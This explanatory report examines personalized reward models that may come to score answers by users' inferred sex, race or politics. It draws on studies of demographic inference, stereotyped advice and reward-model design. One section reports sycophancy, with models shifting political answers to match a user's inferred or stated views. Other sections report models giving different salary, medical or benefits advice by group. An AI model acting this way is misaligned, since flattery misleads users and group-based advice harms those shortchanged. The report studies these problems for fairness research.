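# Personalized reward models that condition on inferred protected attributes

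## Reward models, personalization and protected attributes

A reward model gives an AI system's answer a numerical score that predicts how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other assistants, and sometimes to pick which of an assistant's drafts the user sees. In a personalized reward model, the score also depends on information about the user, so the same answer to the same question can score high for one person and low for another.

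Language models can infer race, sex, age and politics from ordinary text. A personalized reward model can therefore score answers differently for women and men, or for Black and white users, even if nobody entered the users' sex or race. Anti-discrimination law restricts many decisions based on such traits.

### How developers train and use a reward model

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's requests. Second, they collect data on human preferences and train a reward model on it. Third, the language model, usually called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

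The preference data consist mainly of comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt x and two answers, A and B, and marks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If r stands for the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes:

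P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% probability, and with a three-point lead, 95%. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. They depend only on the differences between scores, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

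Physically, a reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which reduces the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer to a single number. For each comparison in the training data, the training program computes a loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

The loss is about 0.05 if the annotator's choice scores three points higher than the rejected answer, and about 3.05 if it scores three points lower. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones.

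A trained reward model can be used without further changes to the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N drafts, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the draft with the highest score, whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10.

In policy training, the size of the lead does matter. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, so that it does not learn to produce nonsense that scores highly. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026), a theoretical paper, gives a formula for the resulting policy. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(ηr), where r is the answer's score and η sets how heavily the score weighs against the penalty. If two answers were equally likely before training, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one become e^(η × lead). A small lead therefore produces a mild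 tendency when η is low and near certainty when η is high. Practical training only approximates this formula, but the direction of the effect is the same.

### One score for everyone, or a score for each user

As usually applied, the Bradley-Terry model allows for random error in people's choices but assumes that all the choices come from one set of scores. That assumption fails when people want different things. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. Their choices pull the shared scores in opposite directions, so the two answers end up with nearly equal scores and the model is of no use to either user.

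When annotators split unevenly between two answers, the reward model scores the majority's choice higher. The score gap that best fits the data is the logarithm of the odds among the annotators' choices. If 70% choose A and 30% choose B, the gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and best-of-two selection then gives everyone A, including the 30% who preferred B.

A comparison also records which answer a person chose but not how much was at stake. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, report, citing earlier work, that the learned reward model ignores a minority's preference when a majority weakly prefers an outcome that would severely disadvantage that minority. Part of the case for personalization is therefore about fairness. Kang describes standard training as treating disagreement between users as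 noise.

Personalization replaces the score r(x, y), where y is any answer, with r(x, y, u). The added term u is the user representation, meaning whatever the reward model holds about the user. It can be a vector of numbers, a written persona, a demographic field or a record of past choices. The rest of the formula stays as it was:

P(user u prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u))

Poddar and colleagues estimate u from a few of the user's comparisons, without demographic data, and then train a policy that adapts its answers to u.

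The user representation u matters only when it changes one answer's score relative to another's. If the model adds half a point to all of one user's scores, that user's predicted preferences and top-ranked drafts do not change.

Studies disagree about how much personalization improves accuracy. Lee and colleagues report that their personalized reward model predicted users' choices better than every alternative they tried, on three datasets. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found no such benefit. They split each user's reward into a shared part and an individual part, and fitted it to two datasets of real preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, removing the individual part changed accuracy on unseen comparisons by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. The individual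 part gave no reliable gain on PRISM either.

The method can detect individual preferences when they exist. On artificial users given preferences that were often opposite, a user's own reward direction outperformed another user's by 40 percentage points. The method could still have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded differently in the data.

In the same experiments, 13 of 1,000 user models fitted with the simplest version of the model had a negative sign, which reversed every ranking for those users. Average accuracy hardly changed. Developers usually watch that figure, so they could therefore miss unequal treatment caused by an individual user's term.

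*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which of two good answers better fits a particular user. It contains 2,830 pairs, each with one answer that meets the user's criteria and one that avoids them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, with averages of at least 4.3 out of 5. For fit to the user's criteria, the average was above 4.8 for answers that met them and below 1.5 for answers that avoided them.

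The best reward model chose correctly 75.94% of the time in its best subject area, without seeing the user's profile. Models fine-tuned for personalization scored between 49% and 68%, though the benchmark has only one question per user and several of those methods are designed to use more. On this evidence, personalized scores are fairly rough guesses about what an individual wants.

### The legal terms in brief

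A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, that a law forbids people to use as a basis for certain decisions. The traits and decisions covered vary from law to law. An inferred attribute is a trait that a system estimates, correctly or not, from text or behaviour without anyone supplying it.

Disparate treatment is the US term for treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when an employer offers a woman less than a man for the same job because she is a woman. The near equivalent in EU and UK law is direct discrimination. Disparate impact is the US term for a neutral practice that burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. For example, an employer might require applicants for a desk job to pass a strength test that more women than men would fail. The term in other legal systems is indirect discrimination.

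### Two users and one salary question

Two hypothetical users, Alex and Robin, live in the same city and have the same occupation, qualifications and experience. Each asks a career assistant, in identical words, what salary to request for a new job. Only their earlier chats with the assistant differ. The assistant has two draft replies, which are identical except that one recommends a higher salary. Both salaries are within the usual range for the job.

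A personalized reward model scores the two drafts for each user. For Alex, the high figure has a margin of +0.3 over the lower one. For Robin its margin is −0.2. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these into predicted preferences:

| User | Margin for the high figure | Predicted preference for the high figure | Best-of-two answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | +0.3 | 57% | high figure |
| Robin | −0.2 | 45% | lower figure |

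Both predictions are close to 50%, and they differ by only 12 percentage points. But best-of-two selection uses only the ranking, so Alex gets the high figure and Robin the lower one every time they ask.

That assumes one draft of each kind. Suppose instead that the policy writes each draft independently, with an even chance of either figure. With two drafts, Alex receives the high figure 75% of the time and Robin 25%, because half the time both drafts contain the same figure. With eight drafts, the rates are 99.6% and 0.4%. Developers generate more drafts to improve quality, but this also widens the gap between the two users, even though the scores don't change.

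Policy training can have a milder effect. By the formula above, a policy that starts with even chances and trains with η = 1 recommends the high figure to Alex 57% of the time and to Robin 45%, matching the predicted preferences. At η = 10, the chances are 95% and 12%. The choice of η, which has nothing to do with either user, therefore determines how much training amplifies a modest difference in scores into a difference in advice.

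The margins don't show why they differ. Robin may have asked for cautious advice in earlier chats, and the model may have responded to that request. Robin's history may also contain traces of sex or ethnic background, and the model may have learned from other users' choices that people who write this way tend to accept lower figures. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. The score predicts what Robin would prefer to read, not what would serve Robin best, and someone can be content with the lower recommendation yet earn less for years because of it.

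### Personalization in current assistants

Assistants with long-term memories of their users are already widely used. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, ChatGPT gained memory in April 2024, mainly for facts that users asked it to keep. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without being asked. The 2026 version expands that process, and OpenAI wants it to cover implicit preferences too, so that a user who once mentioned living near San Francisco gets local suggestions.

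OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources for an answer. Users can look up sources that contributed to an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Robin might therefore never find out which old conversation led to the lower figure.

Personal agents, which act for a user as well as answer questions, go further. OpenAI introduced agents called dots in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, a dot learns its user's preferences and way of thinking as they work together. On 2 December the company opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, and it promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they "learn what matters to you". Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta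 Muse* that dots compete with Meta's agent, Muse.

A policy can personalize its answers without a personalized reward model, because it can read remembered details about the user alongside the question. A reward model with no separate input for user information becomes personalized in effect if developers feed it prompts that contain such details, because the user information u is then part of the prompt x.

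Few public accounts describe the reward scores used to train commercial assistants. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chat models in commercial use, describes a reward that combines a preference model with several models trained on real interactions to predict user behaviour. These models score each response based on the current conversation and the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a chat. The paper describes no separate user profile, but the models' input includes whatever people reveal about themselves in the conversation.

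OpenAI describes a test of ChatGPT's memory that rewards the model for correctly using facts about the user. The right answer differs from user to user, at least in that test. It is unclear from the description whether OpenAI also trains ChatGPT with a personalized reward model.

Companies seldom disclose whether they use personalized reward models. They have also become less open in general. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of AI developers, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new indicators and newly rated companies may account for some of the fall. The index rates developers as most opaque about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release, but it does not single out personalized reward models. Explaining why Alex and Robin received different figures would require information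 from at least two of those areas.

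## What language models infer about a user, and how their answers change

If Robin got the lower salary figure because old chats contained clues to Robin's sex, then the language model must have been able to infer Robin's sex from text, done so without being asked, and changed its answer as a result. Researchers have tested each of these steps, mostly in separate studies, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. For example, a model might correctly guess a user's sex when asked and still recommend the same salary to everyone.

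Most of the studies examine language models that write answers. They are relevant to reward models because a reward model is an adapted language model, so it starts with the same knowledge of how different groups of people write, however sensitive to identity it later becomes in training.

### Guessing a trait on request

Advertisers have inferred gender, age and income from search queries and browsing histories for more than two decades, according to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). Researchers used to need large labelled datasets and a specially trained classifier to infer these attributes from text, but now they can do it by giving a language model a short instruction.

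In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two models to guess whether a writer's views were closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party. Their first set of texts was 22,265 arguments from Debate.org, written by 3,511 users who had named their party. The arguments were filed under 23 headings, including politics, religion and music.

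The second set came from Reddit, where users don't state a party. The researchers sampled 1,000 people from each of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, leaving out anyone whose comments the forum had voted down on average. They labelled each person by forum, then collected up to 100 of that person's recent comments from other forums. To check the labels, they had five people read comments from a sample of users and guess each user's politics. The majority guess matched the label 92% of the time.

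The study reports F1 scores, which combine how many members of a group the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. Random guessing scores about 0.5 here, and a perfect score is 1. From a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, modestly better than chance. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.619 and 0.534.

Both models also rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5, and higher ratings went with better guesses. GPT-4o's least confident guesses were about as good as a coin toss, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. For each user, the researchers therefore kept only the texts on which the model was most confident and took a majority vote of its guesses on them. For Reddit users' comments on general topics, this raised GPT-4o's score from 0.606 for single texts to 0.799 for whole users. On Debate.org, the same method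 reached 0.685, using about 30% of each user's general texts.

Some topics revealed much more than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from arguments about religion, almost as high as its 0.750 from arguments about politics. Science and health came next, at 0.698 and 0.687, and scores were lower for sports, music, fashion and films. The model tended to guess confidently when a text mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift. It also did so for "abortion" and "minimum wage", which members of both parties used about equally often, so it was evidently using the context of these words as well as their frequency.

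These users were easier to classify than most people because they had declared a party or been active in a partisan forum. But both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best models can do now.

The gain from combining texts matters for assistants with memory. Inferring traits is harder with less text, and Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) found in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* that models struggle to infer users' social and demographic traits from a single conversation.

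People can also reveal traits through text they did not write. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) studied 891 Australian Facebook users who had filled in a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser plugin that recorded the adverts they saw. The data covered about 435,000 advert views between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advert in words, summarized what each browsing session suggested about the user, and combined the summaries into a profile.

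The profiles gave the right gender for 75% of users, against 50% for random draws from census figures. They gave the right party preference for 40%, against 20% for random draws. The model's age estimates were off by less than one bracket on average, out of seven brackets. It was right about employment status for 62% of users, but always answering "full-time" would have been right for 57%. It did no better on income than always choosing the most common bracket.

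Six people tried the same task on 100 single sessions. They averaged 74% for gender, and GPT-5 scored 76%. For education, the best model reached 51% and the people reached 34%, though the people looked at the advert images while the models read descriptions.

A model that can search the web can sometimes infer a user's demographics from a username alone. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models the X (formerly Twitter) handles of 1,384 survey participants, and report that the models inferred age, gender, class and politics with reasonable accuracy. An assistant that can browse could therefore learn about Robin from pages Robin never mentioned in a chat.

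### Representing a trait that nobody asked about

A model that answers "is this writer a woman?" may infer the answer only when asked. Researchers use linear probes to test whether the model holds such information during an ordinary conversation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a trait from the long lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes text. If the probe succeeds on new text, the numbers contain information about the trait.

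Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, applied probes to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They built 14,000 artificial conversations from templates. In each one, a simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating an age, gender, race or social class, and then asked for six pieces of advice. The requests mentioned either neutral things, such as bread or watching movies, or things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup, beer or going to the mall.

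The researchers trained the probes only on the introductions, with a "no information" option for users who had said nothing about themselves, and then ran them on the later conversation. Among users who had not mentioned their race, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations after six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

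When the user asked directly about a trait, with a question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers across all traits. They revealed the assumption more often when responding to indirect requests. For example, after a conversation about stereotypically Asian things, a user asked for a story about a festival "from my culture," and Llama wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop.

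In another set of conversations, users stated who they were and then discussed topics associated with a different group. All three models made assumptions about users' gender that contradicted what the users had said. Llama's probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of these conversations. The stereotypes also changed Gemma's answers to indirect questions, in which mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. For example, a man who says he is a man and then talks about designing clothes can get answers written for a woman.

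Before each reading, the researchers inserted the words "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait. That phrase may have prompted the inference, so the readings show that the information was available at that point, but not whether the model would have used it without the phrase.

In 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reported near-perfect probe results for gender, race and class from indirect cues, according to *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). A separate objection to such high accuracies is that a probe can score well simply because the wording of the test conversations gives the trait away. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examines a well-known study by Yida Chen and colleagues (2024), who read users' age, gender, education and class from a Llama 2 model with 94% to 98% accuracy. Language models had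 written the conversations while playing users of each kind. The probes did little better than a baseline that uses cues in the wording for age, gender and class, and no better for education. The critique concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user.

The objection is weaker against Neplenbroek and colleagues. They trained their probes on plain statements such as "I am a 16-year-old" that didn't mention the stereotyped topics, so any link between miso soup and being Asian had to come from the language model.

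The researchers also pushed the models' internal numbers towards the group a user had stated, and the models then mentioned that group more often in their answers. This is better evidence that the represented trait affects what the model writes than a probe reading is. For users who had not stated a group, pushing towards "no information" generally failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

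### Why a wrong inference still matters

If a model recommends lower salaries to users it infers are women, it will also recommend lower salaries to men it misclassifies as women. For example, it might misclassify a man named Robin whose old chats are about clothing design. He would lose as much as a woman would and have even less reason to suspect the cause.

Errors also hide the effect from anyone who compares groups. Imagine a model that recommends $1,000 less whenever it takes the user for a woman, and that guesses correctly for 75% of women and 75% of men. Three-quarters of the women and a quarter of the men then lose $1,000, so the average difference between women and men is only $500. In general, if the model is right for a share a of each group and the inference costs d, the measured gap is:

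gap = (2a − 1) × d

When the model infers sex with 50% accuracy, the gap between men and women disappears, but half of all users still lose $1,000 because of the inference. A study that groups people by their actual sex can therefore find little or no difference even when the inference has a large effect on individuals.

### Answers that differ between groups

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, ran an experiment much like the case of Alex and Robin. They took 8,011 real conversations from the PRISM dataset, whose 1,396 participants had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They added a new question, worded identically for every participant, to the end of each conversation and recorded how Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered. The models had to answer with yes, no or a salary in dollars.

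The researchers designed the questions so that the user's identity should not affect the answer. A doctor checked that the medical symptoms called for the same advice regardless of who had them. The salary questions specified the job, company, location, education and experience.

The study uses two measures. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a model's answers to two groups differ by a statistically significant amount, in either direction. Bias is a consistent leaning across all the questions on one subject. Sensitivity was high. On some subjects, answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, differed on more than half of the questions, where chance alone would produce about 5%. The consistent leanings were these:

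| Subject | Direction of the difference |
|---|---|
| Salary | Lower figures for non-white and mixed-ethnicity users than for white users, and for older users; higher figures for women than men from Llama 3, and for non-binary users than men from Qwen3 |
| Medical | More advice to seek care for non-white users than for white users, but less for mixed-ethnicity and older users; less for non-binary users than men from Qwen3 |
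| Legal | More answers in the user's favor for women and non-binary users from Llama 3, and for Black users from Qwen3; fewer for mixed-ethnicity users from Qwen3 |
| Government benefits | Fewer "eligible" answers for women and non-binary users than for men, from both models |
| Politically charged facts | More liberal answers for women, non-binary and Hispanic users; more conservative ones for Black and older users |

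The largest average salary difference was just over $400. That is less than 1% of a $60,000 salary, much smaller than one might expect from the sensitivity figures. The differences also didn't consistently disadvantage the same groups. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women but told them less often that they qualified for benefits.

Kearney and colleagues picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer. Their sensitivity figures for these subjects are therefore higher than they would be for typical questions. The conversations also differed in content as well as style. Some people had talked about their values or a controversial issue at the researchers' request, and some may have stated their identity outright. The experiment shows that answers differed between groups of users, but it can't show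 that the models inferred the group and acted on it.

To find the cause, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues compared users' demographic traits with other features of a conversation, including its topic, emotions and readability. Topic predicted the models' advice best, and the differences between demographic groups were minimal. Topics partly served as proxies for groups, since different groups tend to talk about different things, but their effect on the advice was often unpredictable. If this explanation is right, Robin could receive a lower figure because of what Robin had talked about, without the model representing Robin's sex.

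### OpenAI's test with names

About a year before Kearney and colleagues, OpenAI reported much lower rates. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took real first messages from ChatGPT users and generated answers to each one with different names, such as Ashley or Anthony, stored in the user's profile or in ChatGPT's memory. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, on 66 common tasks.

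GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Answers vary at random even when the name stays the same, so some pairs look stereotyped by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, such as nursing for John and medicine for Mary. For every model, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% on randomly chosen messages. It was highest on open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% and the other models stayed below 1%. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality between genders or races.

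The figures for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's judgements of gender stereotypes correlated closely with people's (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but for stereotypes about Hispanic users the correlation was only 0.34. Storing the user's name in memory produced harmful stereotypes at roughly twice the rate that a written profile did. On the tasks the team compared, reinforcement learning, which trains a model against a reward, reduced bias to between a third and a twelfth of its earlier level.

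The models are now old, and the test left out most of the information a modern assistant has about its user. It used only the first message of each chat, and only names as cues. The researchers acknowledge that varying names misses differences in how groups write and what they write about.

### Answers that follow the user's politics

Political answers shift much further. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) put opinion-poll questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared their answers with those of American survey respondents. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to believe or want.

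On the 500 questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' 70% to 77% of the time. The researchers then added a sentence in which the user, "as a conservative Republican", asked for the model's view. The share fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. When the user was a progressive Democrat instead, it rose only to between 85% and 93%. Measured by the overall change in answers, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

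Part of the imbalance is a ceiling effect, since the models started close to Democratic views and had little room to move further. Törnberg and Schimmel also think the models had already assumed a left-leaning user. They asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. When the user gave no identity, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a self-described progressive and 19% for a conservative. In a separate test, the models mostly described the unidentified user as a researcher, pollster or academic.

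In the main experiment, however, users stated their politics outright. The models may have taken "as a conservative Republican" partly as a request for a conservative answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly contributed to the results.

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, a user's opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination without naming the user's party. The four opinions were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters. The researchers stored them in ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions, then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT recommended border barriers and fewer regulations to the user with Republican opinions in the custom instructions, and automatic voter registration and clean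 energy to the corresponding Democratic user.

The choice of news stories showed no link to the user's opinions, and the descriptions of climate change were nearly the same for everyone. The study is small, with one answer per user to most questions, so some of the differences may be random. Still, it shows how a few remembered opinions can affect answers on unrelated matters, in chats where the user has said nothing political.

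### Why the results differ in size

The studies gave the models very different cues. A first name reveals little about a person, a whole conversation reveals more, and a stated political party leaves nothing to infer. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compares two gender cues within the same messages, the name at the end and wording that people associate with women or men. Only the wording affected the models' output. Probes also identified the wording style with over 97% accuracy, but the gender of the name with at most 72%. A test that varies only names can therefore find almost no effect in a model that responds strongly to how people write, and results can differ between cues even for the same group.

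The studies also count different things. Kearney and colleagues count any statistically significant change in the probability of a "yes", and with 8,011 conversations even a very small change can be significant. OpenAI counts a difference only if a rater judges that it reinforces a harmful stereotype, so one user could consistently receive lower salary figures without affecting the result if the rater saw no stereotype in them. Averaging lowers the bias score further, because if a model favors women on one question and men on the next, the two differences cancel out, though both count towards sensitivity.

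The results also depend on the choice of questions. Most everyday requests, such as correcting grammar, leave little room for a user's identity to affect the answer. Opinion questions that divide the political parties leave a great deal, and so do medical questions on which the model is uncertain. Salary recommendations are closer to these because they have a range of defensible answers. Rates measured on all of a chatbot's traffic are therefore a poor guide to how a career assistant will behave.

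### Which inferences users accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers things about people from their ChatGPT histories, and asked 18 regular users to rate 215 of its inferences. Most participants were more curious than upset. The average comfort rating was 4 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

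Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to know. Another 22 inferences were wrong and also made people uncomfortable. In one case, the tool treated a detail from a job description as a fact about the participant, who had pasted in the description while applying for the job. A career assistant would see many such documents.

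Participants' comfort also depended on who used the inference. Their average rating was 3.8 for the AI company using it to improve later conversations, 2.6 for advertisers, and 2.3 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Several said they would accept some discomfort if the result was useful to them.

The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT may not make the same ones. The ratings also concern "improving conversations" in general, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they would accept a lower salary recommendation because of an inference about their sex.

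Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences and limit who could use correct ones. They would have to see an inference to do either. Asking the assistant is an unreliable way to find out, since answers from the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested almost never revealed a stereotyped guess when the user asked directly.

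## How a personalized reward model comes to depend on a user's group

Developers can tell a reward model which group a user belongs to, or the model can learn to infer the group from data collected for other reasons. The second case is harder to notice because the system may have no field labeled "sex" or "race". Personalized reward models represent users in different ways, so information about the group can enter at different points.

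### A demographic field in the prompt

The simplest design adds facts about the user to the text that the reward model reads. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tried this with OpenAI's o3 as a judge, a language model that scores answers according to written instructions. The profile gave each user's age, gender, employment, education, English proficiency, marital status, religion, ethnicity and location, so the judge didn't have to infer them. Once the prompt names an ethnicity, the score can depend on it, and the language model already associates that word with particular tastes.

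The field raised o3's accuracy only from 62.4% to 63.3%. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that demographic information made predictions of people's choices worse. Demographic information can also make answers more stereotyped. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that a demographic profile improved the average accuracy of five out of seven language models, but attributes the whole gain to answers that no longer reflected individual differences. Real conversation history partly offset the stereotyping. This study tested models that write answers, so it is indirect evidence about reward models.

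### A vector inferred from past choices

Variational preference learning, a method by Poddar and colleagues, represents each user as a short list of numbers, z, which it infers from the user's past comparisons. The method has three parts.

The first is an encoder, a neural network that reads the user's recorded comparisons, D, and outputs a probability distribution over z:

q(z | D) = a normal distribution with mean μ(D) and variance s²(D)

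This distribution approximates the posterior, which is what one should believe about z after seeing the choices. A wide distribution means that the choices leave much uncertainty about z.

The second part is the reward model, r(x, y, z), which uses z in place of u. It predicts choices with the same formula as other personalized reward models.

The third part is the training objective, which Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write compactly. For each user, training maximizes

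average of log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer | x, z) − β × KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z))

The average runs over the user's comparisons and over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalizes the encoder's distribution for differing from the prior p(z), a standard normal distribution that is the same for every user. KL measures the difference, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The encoder therefore learns to give a user an unusual z only when doing so improves predictions of the user's choices enough to outweigh the penalty.

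The method never uses demographic data. The only information it needs beyond ordinary training data is which comparisons came from the same person. But the encoder is trained to use anything in those comparisons that helps predict the person's other choices. If women and men in the data tend to choose differently, the choices that distinguish them help with prediction, so z can come to encode the user's sex. Poddar and colleagues suggest that z could represent a person's lived experience.

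### A worked example

Suppose half of an assistant's users are women and half are men, and each user is either ambitious or cautious about pay. In this invented population, 30% of women and 70% of men are ambitious. Ambitious users choose the answer with the high salary figure 80% of the time, and cautious users choose it 20% of the time.

Users also choose between a warm answer and a blunt one on unrelated subjects. Women choose the warm answer 80% of the time and men 20%. Within each sex, a user's choice of tone is unrelated to ambition. The model is given users' choices but not their sex.

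Suppose two users, Alex and Robin, are both ambitious. Robin has chosen two warm answers and Alex two blunt ones, and neither has compared answers that give salary advice. The model must predict which salary advice Robin would prefer.

Two warm choices are 16 times as likely from a woman as from a man (0.8² / 0.2²), so the probability that Robin is a woman is 16/17, or 94%. The probability that Robin is ambitious is then 0.94 × 0.3 + 0.06 × 0.7, or about 32%. The probability that Robin would choose the high figure is 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2, or about 39%. The same calculation gives 61% for Alex. Best-of-two selection would give Alex the high figure and Robin the lower one, even though they want the same thing.

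In these data, people who choose warm answers also choose lower salary figures more often, and a model that fits the choices well will reproduce that pattern without having to estimate each user's sex. It makes the same predictions as a model that does estimate each user's sex and applies the average for that sex.

The gap shrinks once Alex and Robin start to compare salary advice. The table assumes that both choose the high figure every time:

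| Salary comparisons on record | Prediction for Alex | Prediction for Robin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 39% |
| 1 | 74% | 59% |
| 2 | 78% | 73% |
| 3 | 80% | 78% |

More warm choices would not help Robin. A third would lower the prediction from 39% to 38%, the average for women, and further ones would keep it there. Even if Robin's history is long, the model may therefore have only a group average to use on the one subject that matters.

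### Sparse data and posterior collapse

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* that researchers often have only 5 to 15 comparisons from each user, on whatever subjects the person happened to raise. Few users will have compared two pieces of salary advice, for example. A model can then predict a user's preferences more accurately by using data from people who made similar choices. If those people mostly belong to the user's group, the model applies the group's average preferences to the user.

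An early guess can also last longer than it should. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, warns that stereotypes can shape an early user model and that the system may then attend mainly to behaviour that confirms it. A career assistant could have the same problem because it selects which drafts the user sees. If it shows Robin only answers with lower figures, Robin can never choose a higher one, and the model stays at the first row of the table above.

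Sparse data can also have the opposite effect. Kim and Kim found that variational preference learning is prone to posterior collapse, in which the reward model ignores z and scores answers the same way for everyone. They give two reasons. Human feedback is noisy and hard to compress into one vector, so z is unreliable early in training. The reward model can also already predict most choices from the prompt and answer alone, so it learns not to use z.

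One test for collapse creates an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every comparison. A working encoder should place the two far apart. With Llama 3.2 3B on a simple dataset about pets, the encoder separated them, and the mean of z roughly changed sign. With Llama 3.1 8B on the same data, the encoder gave a user and their opposite the same vector. On harder datasets with two or four types of user, all the types merged into one cluster.

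In a collapsed model, z has no effect, so the model can't use it to treat Robin differently. It gives Robin the majority's scores, which is the problem personalization was meant to fix. Developers may not realize that their model isn't personalized.

### Shared base rewards and learned embeddings

Reward factorization, the approach of Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, builds each user's reward from a small set of shared ones:

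r(x, y, u) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y)

All users share the base rewards φ, and each user has their own weights λ. To learn both, the researchers arrange the data in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in the table, and further training refines them.

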